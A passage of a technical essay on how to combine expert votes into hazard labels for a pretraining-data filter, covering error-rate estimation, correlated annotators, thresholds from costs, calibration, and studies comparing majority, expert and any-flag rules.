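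Li and Hai reach a similar conclusion with a model in which each voter's decision depends on a hidden score, part of which all the voters share. They measured an average correlation of about 0.6 between the scores of freely downloadable language models from different families. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of infinitely many voters with that correlation would still be wrong 14% of the time. Human experts may have less in common than language models do, so this figure is only a rough guide.

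The choice of experts can reduce the problem. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews work by Krishna Ladha showing that majorities can become more accurate when different groups tend to make opposite mistakes. A virologist and a chemist may therefore be more useful together than two virologists, if each knows enough to recognise the hazards.

### Estimating each expert's error rates

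If experts differ in ability, their votes should have different weights. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate the experts' ability and the true answers together, without knowing the answers in advance. They applied it to medical records, where doctors' accounts of the same patient can conflict.

For yes-or-no labels, the method gives each expert a recall and a false-positive rate. In the version that Raykar and colleagues describe, it starts from the vote shares and works as follows:

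1. Treat each document's vote share as a first guess at its probability of being hazardous.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate the experts' error rates. A document with probability 0.4 counts as 0.4 of a hazardous document and 0.6 of a harmless one. An expert's estimated recall is the fraction of this hazardous total that the expert flagged.
3. Use the estimated error rates and base rate to recalculate each document's probability, multiplying the odds for each flag and non-flag as in the vote-share calculation above.
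4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

The result can overturn a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, restated in terms of hazards, 20% of documents are hazardous, and three annotators have recalls of 0.75, 0.65 and 0.90 and false-positive rates of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. The first two flag a document and the third does not. The evidence for hazard is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10, or 0.00975, and the evidence against is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80, or 0.0768. The probability of hazard is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%.

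In a simulation with 12 invented annotators and 1,500 items, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that this method recovered the true label 6 to 7 percentage points more often than majority vote. The advantage shrank to 3.0–3.5 points without the two annotators who were usually wrong, and grew to 8.7–10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. Hazard experts may well miss positives more often too, but their recall would be much harder to estimate than in the simulation, where half the items were positive. If 1% of documents are hazardous, an expert who reads 1,000 will see only about ten hazardous ones. Catching eight of ten is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 44% to 97%, even if we know which ten are hazardous.

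The model also assumes that an expert's error rates are the same for every document. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that this is not quite true of radiologists, some of whom are especially good at finding certain kinds of tumour. The assumption would fail badly for the lone specialist, whose recall is high in one subject and ordinary elsewhere. The model would give that expert a single average weight. Fitting the model separately for each subject would help, but would leave even fewer hazardous documents for each estimate.

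The other main assumption is that the experts vote independently. Suppose two of the five experts in the main example always vote alike. If both of them and one other expert flag a document, the calculation that assumes independence gives a 65% probability of hazard. But the two matching flags are one piece of evidence, and counting them once reduces the probability to 10%.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) addresses this with an Ising model, which gives each voter a tendency to flag and each pair of voters a coupling that measures how strongly their votes move together. If the couplings are the same for hazardous and harmless documents, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the overlap. If the couplings differ, the pattern of agreement is also evidence. In an extreme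 case that the paper analyses, every voter flags half of the documents in each class, so no single vote is informative. But the voters tend to agree on only one of the classes, so whether they agree indicates the document's class.

With six language models as voters, the method correctly classified 79% of online comments as toxic or not, compared with 72% for a weighted vote that assumed independence and 69% for a simple majority vote. The reference labels were also a form of majority vote, since a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its human annotators had marked it so. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the method would beat a majority vote of human experts.

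It also needs more data. For five experts, it has 30 numbers to estimate (10 couplings and 5 tendencies for each of the two classes), while Dawid and Skene's model has 10 error rates. Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted their model to as many as 3,000 comments, sampled evenly across levels of toxicity. A random sample of documents would contain too few hazards to estimate that many numbers reliably.

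### What counts as an error if hazard is a value judgement

These calculations assume that each document has a true label, independent of what the experts think. Suppose instead that 40% of all qualified experts would flag a document, and that they differ only in how much risk they accept. A randomly chosen panel of five would label it hazardous 32% of the time under majority vote and 92% of the time under the any-flag rule. The facts about the document can't show that either label is an error, so judging that requires some other standard.

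Dawid and Skene's method would still produce a probability for each label. It would treat a tolerant expert's labels as missed hazards and a cautious expert's as false alarms, and reweight their votes accordingly. A reader could not tell from the resulting probabilities that the experts had disagreed about values.

Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine opinions and preferences, offers other ways to judge the rules. One is anonymity, which Bachmann and colleagues define as ignoring who cast each vote. Majority vote and the any-flag rule both satisfy it. Weighting experts by estimated accuracy and giving one person the final say both violate it. Violating anonymity is acceptable if the weights reflect knowledge of virology, but giving one expert's tolerance for risk more weight needs another justification. Majority vote also treats the two possible answers alike, while the any-flag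 rule deliberately favours "hazardous".

How much authority the experts should have depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), which is about the people whose ratings help train chatbots, describes three roles. Annotators can apply the designers' idea of harm, provide evidence about a fact, or have the authority to decide what counts as harmful. Those who have this authority should be representative of the public, and it would make little sense to check their answers against a set of correct ones. Biosecurity experts are good sources of evidence about what a protocol can do, but nobody selected them to represent the public's tolerance for risk.

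*The Consensus Trap* (2026) goes further and criticises majority vote for silencing minority views about toxicity and safety, where it says there is no universal truth. This criticism is persuasive for offensive language, where people with different backgrounds may reasonably object to different things. It is less persuasive for the factual part of a hazard label, because outvoting two experts who wrongly believe that a protocol works does them no injustice.

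It may therefore help to ask experts about each fact separately. Suppose that, under a policy, the virology paper is hazardous only if its method would work on the more dangerous virus and the paper adds to what is already public. Five experts could answer as follows.

| Expert | Would the method work? | Does the paper add anything? | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
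| C | Yes | No | No |
| D | No | Yes | No |
| E | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the experts answer yes to each question, so the paper is hazardous under the policy. But only two experts flag it, so a majority vote on the flags labels it harmless. The Encyclopedia says the better procedure depends on what the voters are competent to judge. Virologists may be good judges of whether the method works but less sure what is easy to find online. A team that records separate answers can put each question to the people best able to answer it.

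The policy is a better place to settle the value judgement. The Encyclopedia notes that jury theorems can apply even to standards that people construct, provided they construct them before the vote. Bachmann and colleagues suggest letting the people affected vote on types of data to exclude, since few will have opinions about individual documents. For numerical limits, they point to median-based methods, which reduce the influence of extreme answers. Once a policy is in place, an expert can be right or wrong about whether a document meets it, so the error rates in the calculations have a clear meaning again.

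## What a classifier learns from each kind of label

A labelling rule affects the filter only through the scores that the classifier learns to give, and those depend on how training works.

### The score estimates the average label

Engineers usually train a classifier by minimising the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. For a document with label y and score s, the loss is

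−y log s − (1 − y) log(1 − s)

If the label is 1, a score of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a score of 0.1 costs 2.30.

Suppose the training data contains many virology papers that the classifier can't tell apart, so it gives them all the same score s. If their labels average a, their average loss is −a log s − (1 − a) log(1 − s). The slope of this loss with respect to s is −a/s + (1 − a)/(1 − s), which is zero only when s = a, so the loss is lowest when the score equals the average label. For example, if three of ten such papers are labeled 1 and the other seven are labeled 0, the loss is lowest when all ten score 0.3.

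The same algebra works for labels between 0 and 1. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) use it in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* to argue for training on vote shares, because the best possible score for a document is then its vote share.

Each rule therefore gives the classifier a different quantity to estimate:

- With soft labels, it is the expected vote share.
- With majority vote, it is the probability that most of the panel would flag the document.
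- With the any-flag rule, it is the probability that at least one expert would.
- With adjudication, it is the probability that the process would end in a hazardous label.

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated to any of these targets, but none of them is the probability that a document is hazardous. In the previous section's main example, a perfectly calibrated classifier would give a certainly harmless document a score of 0.05 with soft labels, 0.001 with majority vote and 0.23 with the any-flag rule.

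Majority labels also push a classifier's scores towards 0 and 1 as the panel grows. If 60% of experts would flag a document, the probability that a panel's majority flags it is 0.68 with five experts and 0.85 with 25. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) prove in *How many labelers do you have?* that in a simple linear model this exaggeration grows with the square root of the number of annotators. Training on every vote recovers the probability that a single annotator would choose the label.

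A classifier can learn the chance that an expert would flag a document even if only one randomly chosen expert labels each one, because the labels on similar documents average out to that chance.

### When the choice of rule is only a choice of threshold

Suppose the experts are interchangeable, so that each one flags document x with the same probability q(x), independently of the others. With five experts, the three targets are:

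- soft labels: q
- any-flag rule: 1 − (1 − q)⁵
- majority vote: 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

Their slopes are 1, 5(1 − q)⁴ and 30q²(1 − q)², all positive when q is between 0 and 1. A document with a higher q therefore gets a higher score under every rule. With unlimited data and a classifier flexible enough to learn q(x), all three rules rank the documents identically. Each classifier can then remove the same set of documents as any other if its threshold is adjusted.

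| Chance that each expert flags it (soft-label score) | Any-flag score | Majority score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.001 |
| 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.018 |
| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.9997 | 0.94 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the any-flag classifier removes documents that more than 13% of experts would flag, and the majority classifier removes those that more than half would flag. But lowering the majority classifier's threshold to 0.018 would make it remove the same documents as the any-flag classifier. Two teams that disagree about the labelling rule may therefore be disagreeing about where to set the threshold.

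This result can still hold when experts' errors are correlated because several of them miss the same obscure step. If the text itself causes the misses, every expert has a low q for that document.

A shared ranking can still be a poor ranking of hazard. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves that noisy labels preserve the true order under certain conditions, mainly that errors are most common on documents that are about equally likely to be hazardous or not. This condition is plausible for ordinary borderline papers, but much less so for a clear hazard that only a specialist would recognise.

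### One specialist, two opposite rankings

The equivalence fails when experts are not interchangeable. Suppose the same five experts, one of them a specialist, read every document. The specialist always flags the first document, and the other four never do. Each of the five flags the second document with probability 0.2.

| | Soft labels | Any-flag rule | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the specialist flags it | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 |
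| Each expert flags it with probability 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.06 |

Soft labels rank the two documents equally, the any-flag rule ranks the specialist's document higher, and majority vote ranks it lower. No threshold on the majority classifier can remove the specialist's document while keeping the other, so lowering the threshold can't replace the any-flag rule if the aim is to catch hazards that only one panel member can recognise.

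If readers are assigned at random and a fifth of a large pool of experts have the relevant specialism, each reader has a 0.2 chance of flagging either document, so the votes no longer distinguish the two. A third of the panels would also contain no such specialist. A team that wants to preserve specialist knowledge should record who cast each flag and make sure that a relevant specialist reads each document.

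Even with interchangeable experts, a weak classifier can rank documents differently depending on how the labels are combined. Suppose it can't distinguish the documents within each of two groups. In the first group, every expert flags the same fifth of the documents and no others. In the second, each expert independently flags each document with probability 0.2. Soft labels give both groups a score of 0.20. The any-flag rule gives the first group 0.20 and the second 0.67, while majority vote gives them 0.20 and 0.06. This time majority vote ranks the group with the unanimous flags higher, and that group probably contains more real hazards.

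### Limited data and uneven panels

Two rules for combining labels may produce the same ranking given enough data, but when data is limited, the classifier can learn that ranking faster with one rule than with the other. Which rule is faster depends on whether a flag from only one expert is evidence of a hazard.

Suppose that documents with a q of 0.05 are in fact riskier than those with a q of 0.02. Among 1,000 documents of each kind, the any-flag rule produces about 226 positive labels for the riskier group and 96 for the other. Majority vote produces about one and none, so the classifier has almost no evidence of the difference to learn from.

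In the previous section's main example, however, most lone flags are mistakes. If ten of 1,000 similar documents are hazardous, the number expected at a 1% base rate, majority vote produces about 11 positive labels, compared with about one if none are hazardous. The any-flag rule produces about 234 positive labels with the ten hazards and 226 without them. That difference is smaller than the typical chance variation of about 13, so the count doesn't reliably show whether the hazards are present. Soft labels fall in between, with about 288 flags with the hazards and 250 without them, and a typical chance variation of 15.

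Cheng and colleagues compare training on majority labels with training on every vote as the number of annotators grows. If the model correctly describes how flags depend on the text, using every vote makes the variance of the estimated ranking inversely proportional to the number of votes. With majority labels, the variance falls only with the square root of that number, because a majority label is informative mainly for documents on which the vote could go either way.

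But the advantage reverses if the model is wrong about how annotators behave. Extra votes then eventually stop improving the classifier trained on all of them, while the one trained on majority labels keeps improving slowly. Cheng and colleagues also found little difference between the methods on a full set of 10,000 photographs, because annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of them. The difference appeared when they kept only the contested images.

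Uneven panel sizes can change how the classifier ranks documents. Under the any-flag rule, a document type with a q of 0.10 and ten readers has a target of 0.65, while one with a q of 0.25 and three readers has a target of 0.58. If a team sends virology papers to larger panels than chemistry papers, the classifier will overestimate the hazard of virology papers. Majority vote has the opposite bias for documents that most experts would not flag, because a larger panel is less likely to produce a majority by chance. Soft labels avoid both biases because the expected vote share does not depend on panel size, although a vote share from three readers is noisier than one from ten.

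### The threshold that follows from the costs

Let p be the probability that a document is hazardous, c_b the cost of removing a harmless document and c_h the cost of keeping a hazardous one. Removing the document has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_b, and keeping it has an expected cost of p × c_h. Removal is cheaper when

p > c_b / (c_b + c_h)

Elkan (2001) derives a general version of this formula in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If keeping a hazardous document is 99 times as bad as removing a harmless one, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. In the main example, a document with two flags out of five has a 2.4% probability of being hazardous and should be removed, while a document with one flag has a 0.03% probability and should be kept.

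The formula assumes that correct decisions cause no loss, but removing a hazardous virology paper also removes whatever legitimate science it contains. If that loss equals c_b, the threshold becomes c_b/c_h, or 0.0101 instead of 0.0100. The simplification hardly matters here because c_h is so much larger than c_b.

Differences between documents matter more. Elkan gives the example of a bank that loses the amount of any fraudulent card payment it approves, so it should refuse large payments at a lower probability of fraud than small ones. A developer could similarly set a lower threshold for documents about pandemic viruses than for documents about mild irritants.

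The formula also treats each document separately, but the harm from keeping one document can depend on which others are kept. If a model can learn a protocol from any one of ten copies, removing nine achieves little.

### From the classifier's score to the probability of hazard

The 0.01 threshold applies to the probability of hazard, which none of the rules' targets supplies directly. If a rule's recall and false-positive rate are known and are the same for all documents, the conversion is simple. As Menon and colleagues show in a more general form, the expected label is

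recall × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

With soft labels in the main example, a p of 0.01 corresponds to a score of 0.80 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or about 0.058.

Choosing a threshold is harder when error rates vary between documents. Suppose experts are equally likely to err in either direction, at a rate of 5% on some documents and 20% on others. A p of 0.01 corresponds to a score of 0.059 on the first kind of document and 0.206 on the second. Menon and colleagues prove that 0.5 is the only threshold that stays the same whatever these error rates are, but a developer who is worried about misses needs a much lower one.

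The labelled sample may also be richer in hazards than the corpus, and Elkan gives the correction. If a document has probability p under the sample's base rate b, its probability under the corpus's base rate b′ is

p′ = b′(p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′)

This correction is easier to apply with odds. The developer divides a document's odds of being hazardous by the sample's odds and multiplies by the corpus's. Suppose half the sample is hazardous but only 1% of the corpus is. A document with even odds in the sample then has odds of 1 to 99 in the corpus, a probability of 0.01. If only 0.1% of the corpus were hazardous, a document would need a probability of 0.91 in the sample to reach 0.01 in the corpus. A very cautious developer might therefore be right to choose a threshold that looks very lax, such as 0.91.

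The next table combines the two conversions for the main example. It shows the score at which the probability that a document in the corpus is hazardous reaches 0.01, if 1% of the corpus is hazardous.

| Hazardous share of the labelled sample | Soft labels | Majority vote | Any-flag rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in the corpus | 0.058 | 0.011 | 0.234 |
| 50% | 0.425 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

In the top row, the any-flag threshold is only 0.008 above the 0.226 that a certainly harmless document should score, so a small upward error in the scores could remove most of the corpus. Majority labels leave more room in relative terms, since their threshold is about nine times the score of a harmless document.

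Elkan's correction assumes that only the base rate differs between the sample and the corpus, so the hazardous documents in the sample must resemble those in the corpus, and so must the harmless ones. This holds if the team adds hazardous documents at random from all those in the corpus, but not if it finds its sample with a keyword search, because the harmless documents will then be mostly biology papers rather than recipes. The correction may also be unnecessary after a keyword search, because the search selects documents by their text, so a document with a given text is as likely to be hazardous in the sample as in the corpus. However, the classifier will have seen few documents without the keywords, so its scores for them will be unreliable.

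### Calibration at very low scores

With a threshold of 0.01, the difference between probabilities of 0.002 and 0.018 decides whether a document stays. The expected calibration error (ECE), a common summary measure, can miss this difference completely. ECE sorts documents into bins by score, often 15 bins of equal width, and compares each bin's average score with the observed frequency. With 15 bins, the lowest runs from 0 to about 0.067, so both probabilities fall in it.

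Suppose half the documents in that bin score 0.002 and have a true probability of 0.018, while the other half score 0.018 and have a true probability of 0.002. The average score and the average frequency are both 0.01, so the ECE is zero even though the filter makes the wrong decision on every document.

Narrower bins would reveal the problem but would require a lot of expert labour. Even if a team checks 1,000 documents that score about 0.01 and finds ten hazards, the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency still runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

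A team can also choose the threshold empirically. Lecture slides from SLDS LMU, a machine-learning group in Munich, recommend totaling the errors, weighted by severity, at several thresholds on held-out data, because a wrong model or limited data can make the theoretical threshold a poor choice. In their credit-scoring example, the threshold with the lowest total differed substantially from the theoretical one. For a hazard filter, the held-out labels would have to come from a source other than the votes used to make the training labels.

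### Why majority labels are a poor test of calibration

Calibration tests usually treat the majority label as the right answer. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) argues that such a test rates a classifier as miscalibrated even when it predicts the annotators' votes perfectly.

Their argument uses an imaginary classifier that always outputs the exact vote shares. For the virology paper, it gives "harmless" a probability of 0.6, which counts as a correct prediction because "harmless" is also the majority label. Its top choice matches the majority label for every document, so it is right 100% of the time. But it reports less than 100% confidence whenever annotators disagree, and ECE counts the difference as error. To reach zero ECE, it would have to misreport the votes by claiming 100% confidence even when annotators disagree.

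Baan and colleagues tested this on about 1,500 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. The perfect predictor had an ECE of 0.25, which was worse than the 0.14 that RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, had. They then applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, which makes all of a model's scores more or less extreme by adjusting a single number. Its ECE fell to 0.03, but its average distance from the human vote shares only fell from 0.26 to 0.22.

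This adjustment can even do harm, as Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show with simulated data in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. Annotators split 70 to 30 on some of the items. Temperature scaling on majority labels reduced the error measured against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but increased the error measured against individual annotators' labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) found that models adjusted to majority labels matched the vote shares less well than models adjusted to the vote shares themselves, in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

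Adjusting a classifier takes only one vote per item, because single votes on similar items average out to the vote share. On photographs with about 51 votes each, Tao and colleagues measured an error of 4.29% after adjusting to majority labels, 1.51% after adjusting to all the votes and 1.53% after adjusting to a single random vote per image.

Baan and colleagues propose replacing ECE with the distance between the predicted and observed vote shares for each item. With two labels, this is the gap between the score and the vote share. It works well with 100 votes but not with five. If each expert has a 5% chance of flagging a document, the correct score is 0.05, but a panel of five will leave it unflagged 77% of the time, so a score of 0 has a smaller average gap than the correct score. Squaring the gap, as the Brier score does, fixes this because the average squared gap is smallest when the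 score equals the expected vote share.

The argument also assumes that annotators are interchangeable and that their disagreements reflect real differences in judgment. If some flags are mistakes, a classifier that reproduces the vote shares reproduces those mistakes too. If a developer's policy is to remove whatever most experts would flag, majority labels are the right test for a classifier trained to predict them. Scores need testing against the quantity they are meant to estimate. For a threshold based on the harm from each kind of error, that quantity is the probability of hazard.

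### One label on many documents or several on few

A team with a fixed number of expert labels can collect one label on each of many documents or several on each of a few. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that one label per item is better for finding out which of two classifiers is more accurate, if the budget is large enough.

Suppose each label is correct 75% of the time. A majority vote of three is then correct 84% of the time, which makes the measured difference between the classifiers 1.375 times as large. Using the same number of labels on three times as many documents, with one label each, helps more because it reduces the random variation by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. A three-person vote never increases the measured difference by more than a factor of 1.5, however accurate the labels are. Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings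 by computer and found no convincing exception under their assumptions.

The result applies to hazard filters only if those assumptions hold. Single labels must be right more often than wrong, which is untrue for hazards only a specialist can recognise. Unlabelled documents must be cheap, and label errors must not favour the worse classifier. Dorner and Hardt also exclude cases where the aim is to measure a classifier's exact error rate.

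More importantly, the theorem is about accuracy, and recall behaves differently when hazards are rare. In the main example, a single expert flags 800 hazardous documents and 4,950 harmless ones. Suppose one filter removes 90% of hazardous documents and 2% of harmless ones, while a second removes 80% and 5%. If recall is measured against the expert's flags, and the filters' mistakes are unrelated to the expert's, the first filter scores 14% and the second 15%. The worse filter scores higher because most of the flagged documents are harmless, and it removes more of those. With majority labels from five experts, the measured recalls are 80% and 72%, which are still too low but rank the filters correctly.

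The theorem does not cover training either, and the studies that Dorner and Hardt review reach different conclusions. One found that repeated labels were better for some decision trees when the labels were very noisy. Another found that single labels on more items were better for fine-tuning language models with realistic levels of noise. A hazard-labelling team could reasonably use single readings for much of its training data and keep its panels for the test set, because measuring recall accurately requires knowing which documents are hazardous.

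## Experiments with majority, expert and any-flag labels

Several research groups have compared labelling rules using the same texts and classifier and changing only the rule that turns votes into hard labels. Most studied abusive language, where a flag is a vote that a post is offensive, sexist or toxic.

Some of these findings should carry over to hazard labels. A classifier learns to estimate the average label whatever the topic, so a rule's extra positives should affect its predictions in a similar way. But the annotators were mostly crowd workers or students. A flag from only one of them rarely reflects knowledge that the others lack, so these experiments can't show the any-flag rule's main advantage. The texts are also short, whereas the dangerous step in a scientific paper may be one line in a long methods section. And in many of these datasets a quarter or more of the posts are positive,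 which makes false positives seem less harmful than they would be in a corpus where 1% of documents are hazardous.

### How many texts each rule labels positive

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) gives full vote counts for 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter. Five crowd workers judged whether each tweet was offensive. The table shows the share of tweets that each rule would label offensive, calculated from those counts.

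| Flags required, of five | Annotated tweets | Estimate for the whole pool | OffensEval sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any-flag) | 65.9% | 34.9% | 35.6% |
| 2 | 46.9% | 19.4% | 29.8% |
| 3 (majority) | 31.3% | 11.4% | 25.2% |
| 4 | 18.4% | 7.0% | 20.2% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 8.1% | 3.4% | 11.3% |

The first column overstates disagreement, because Leonardelli and colleagues picked many tweets on which five classifiers disagreed. The second column uses their estimate for the pool of about 400,000 tweets from which they drew the sample. For the third, they re-annotated 1,173 tweets from OffensEval, a competition in detecting offensive language.

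Switching from majority vote to the any-flag rule triples the number of positives in the pool but adds only about 40% in the OffensEval sample, whose creators sought out offensive tweets. In the earlier calculation with a 1% base rate, the any-flag rule produced 22 times as many positives as majority vote. When real positives are rarer, annotators have more harmless text to flag by mistake, so the increase could be much larger for hazard labels than for tweets.

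About 44% of the flagged tweets in the pool would have only one flag. Leonardelli and colleagues had already removed the work of anyone who scored below 70% on tweets with known answers.

### Test labels made by the same rule

Most of these experiments report F1, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The score depends heavily on who labelled the test set.

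Suppose one classifier perfectly reproduces the majority labels on the 10,753 tweets, and another does the same for the any-flag labels. If the test uses majority labels, the first has an F1 of 1. The second finds all 3,368 positives but also marks 3,716 other tweets, so its precision is 48% and its F1 is 0.64. If the test uses any-flag labels, the F1 scores swap, so neither test shows which classifier is better at finding offensive tweets.

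This problem remains when the annotators are experts. In *How Many Annotators Do We Need?* (2020), twelve pathologists marked dividing cells in tissue images, and the test set contained the cells that at least seven of them marked. The best classifiers came from the training labels that agreed most with the majority, which a majority-based test would favour. Individual pathologists had F1 scores between 0.64 and 0.85 against the majority, so a classifier that perfectly copied the lowest-scoring pathologist would have scored poorly even if that pathologist had noticed something the others missed.

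One partial remedy is to test every classifier on every kind of label. *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning* did this with four kinds of labels for prostate scans, and treated the pathologists' labels as the gold standard. Another partial remedy is to stop combining the test votes. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes a method that compares a classifier with each annotator's own stable opinion. Classifiers scored much lower by this method than researchers had reported.

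### Majority, expert and minority labels for sexism

The most detailed comparison of majority and expert labels is *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard, 2024). It trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to detect sexism. The first dataset had about 5,700 tweets with five annotators each. The second had 20,000 posts from Gab and Reddit with three annotators each, plus a label from an expert.

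Replacing majority vote with the expert's labels changed which posts in the second dataset were labelled sexist, but barely changed how many. The expert labelled 24.27% of posts sexist, and majority vote labelled 24.38%. They disagreed on 3.4% of posts, so the expert must have added the label to about 1.6% and removed it from about 1.7%. Pandya and colleagues conclude that expert labels are more sensitive to sexism, but these figures show no such difference.

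Neither rule was consistently better for training classifiers. BERT's F1 was 0.81 with expert labels and 0.80 with majority labels, while RoBERTa's was 0.79 with expert labels and 0.80 with majority labels. Each classifier was apparently tested on labels from its own rule, so even a larger difference would have been hard to interpret. *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* has the same limitation. It compared two forms of adjudication, and F1 was 0.790 when the original pathologists agreed on the labels together and 0.791 when a third pathologist settled disagreements.

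Pandya and colleagues also tried a "minority" rule, which gives each post the label that the fewest annotators chose. With two possible labels, this reverses the majority's decision on every contested post. A tweet with one flag out of five is labeled sexist, as it would be under the any-flag rule, but a tweet with four flags is labeled not sexist, so the results don't test the any-flag rule.

The reported figures are enough to calculate how the any-flag rule would have changed the labels. In the first dataset, annotators disagreed on 34% of the tweets, and reversing the majority label on those tweets raised the share labeled sexist from 31.5% to 34.3%. The majority must therefore have overruled at least one sexist flag on about 18.4% of all tweets and upheld the flags on about 15.6%. The any-flag rule would label about 50% of the tweets sexist, and a rule requiring unanimity would label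 about 16%.

An expert read 100 contested posts from each dataset and found a reasonable justification for the overruled minority's label in 69% of the first set and 76% of the second. This test is lenient, since people can reasonably disagree about sexism. A hazard flag based on a false belief about a protocol would fail a stricter standard. In AI safety labeling, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups followed rules that marked some items unsafe when the overall majority had called them safe.

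Training widened the gap between the majority and minority rules. In the first dataset, the share of tweets labeled sexist differed by 2.9 percentage points between the two rules. But BERT predicted that 31.5% of tweets were sexist after training on majority labels and 43.4% after training on minority labels, a gap of 11.9 points. For RoBERTa the gap was 20.3 points. In the second dataset, the labels differed by 3.5 points, while the predictions differed by 7.6 points for BERT and 5.5 for RoBERTa.

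The threshold may explain much of this. Suppose each of five annotators has a 20% chance of flagging each of 1,000 similar tweets. The minority rule labels about 615 of them sexist. A classifier trained on these labels that can't distinguish between the tweets scores each at about 0.61, so with the usual threshold of 0.5 it classifies all 1,000 as sexist. The any-flag rule would have the same effect, so a developer who trains on any-flag labels and leaves the threshold at 0.5 could remove a far larger share of text than the rule labels as hazardous.

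The second dataset also divided sexism into 11 categories. Five of the subtler or rarer ones, including threats and dehumanisation, made up 10.9% of the majority-vote labels, 12.0% of the expert's labels and 26.1% of the minority-rule labels. The size of these differences is uncertain because another table in the paper shows smaller ones for some categories. Annotators could choose only one category per post, and when several fitted, most chose the more obvious one. A hazard-labelling team could avoid this problem by asking about each type of hazard separately.

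### Any-flag labels from five neuropathologists

Direct tests of the any-flag rule are rare, and the closest one used images. In *Deep learning from multiple experts improves identification of amyloid neuropathologies*, Wong, Tang and colleagues (2022) asked five experts to label 20,099 images of brain tissue for three kinds of protein deposit linked to Alzheimer's disease. They made five sets of labels, in which a deposit counted as present if at least one, two, three, four or all five experts flagged it. They trained classifiers on each set and on each expert's labels alone.

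The experts often disagreed about cored plaques, a kind of deposit. Of the images in which at least one expert saw a cored plaque, 44% had only one flag and 11% had all five. The any-flag rule therefore produced about nine times as many positives as requiring all five experts to agree, close to the ratios of eight for the annotated tweets and ten for the whole pool. Training in the subject evidently doesn't guarantee fewer items flagged by only one person.

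Wong and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and so doesn't depend on one threshold. For cored plaques, the classifiers trained on combined votes averaged 0.73 and those trained on single experts 0.67. For a rarer deposit, found in about 2% of images, the averages were 0.54 and 0.48. These scores came from testing each classifier on the kind of label it was trained on, but the researchers also tested every classifier on all ten sets of labels. The combined-vote classifiers still did better on average when the test labels came from individual experts, which should have favoured the classifiers trained to copy those experts.

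This is good evidence for combining several experts' votes instead of relying on one expert. It is much weaker evidence about how many flags to require, because the averages pool all five rules. For a second phase with new patients, Wong and colleagues chose the classifier trained on labels that required two flags, but compared it with the single-expert classifiers, not with majority vote.

### Leaving out close votes

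A less extreme way to favour caution is to leave some close votes out of the training data. Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025), in *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, did this with 1,983 Wikipedia comments, most of which had five student annotators. They presented the work at a workshop on perspectivism, the view that datasets should preserve annotators' differing judgements. With five votes, their rule is:

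- three or more toxic votes: toxic
- two toxic votes: discard the comment
- one or no toxic votes: not toxic

Pachinger and colleagues say these labels reduce false negatives by being more sensitive to minority opinions. But every five-vote comment that keeps a label gets the same one it would get by majority vote, and a lone flag is still ignored. They also didn't train a classifier on majority labels for comparison, or count false negatives or false positives. The rule is therefore meant to reduce false negatives but hasn't been shown to, and its effect on false positives is unknown.

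The rule could plausibly make a classifier more sensitive. If 40% of annotators would flag a certain kind of comment, discarding those with exactly two flags raises the share labelled toxic from 32% under majority vote to 49%, so the classifier should give such comments higher scores. Unlike the any-flag rule, this rule barely affects comments that only 5% of annotators would flag.

RoBERTa reached an F1 of 0.90 on these labels, but the same rule had removed the two-flag comments from the test data. The virology paper, with two flags out of five, would have been missing from both training and testing. The closest Pachinger and colleagues came to checking for misses was reading 50 of the 155 comments labeled toxic in the original dataset but neither toxic nor vulgar under the new labels. By their own definition, one of the 50 was toxic and 12 were debatable.

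Leonardelli and colleagues measured how leaving out close votes affects a classifier. Training on 1,800 tweets on which at least four annotators agreed gave an F1 of 0.755. Adding 900 tweets with three-to-two votes, labelled by majority, lowered the F1 slightly, to 0.745. Giving those 900 tweets random labels instead lowered it further, to 0.719, so even a three-to-two majority carries some information.

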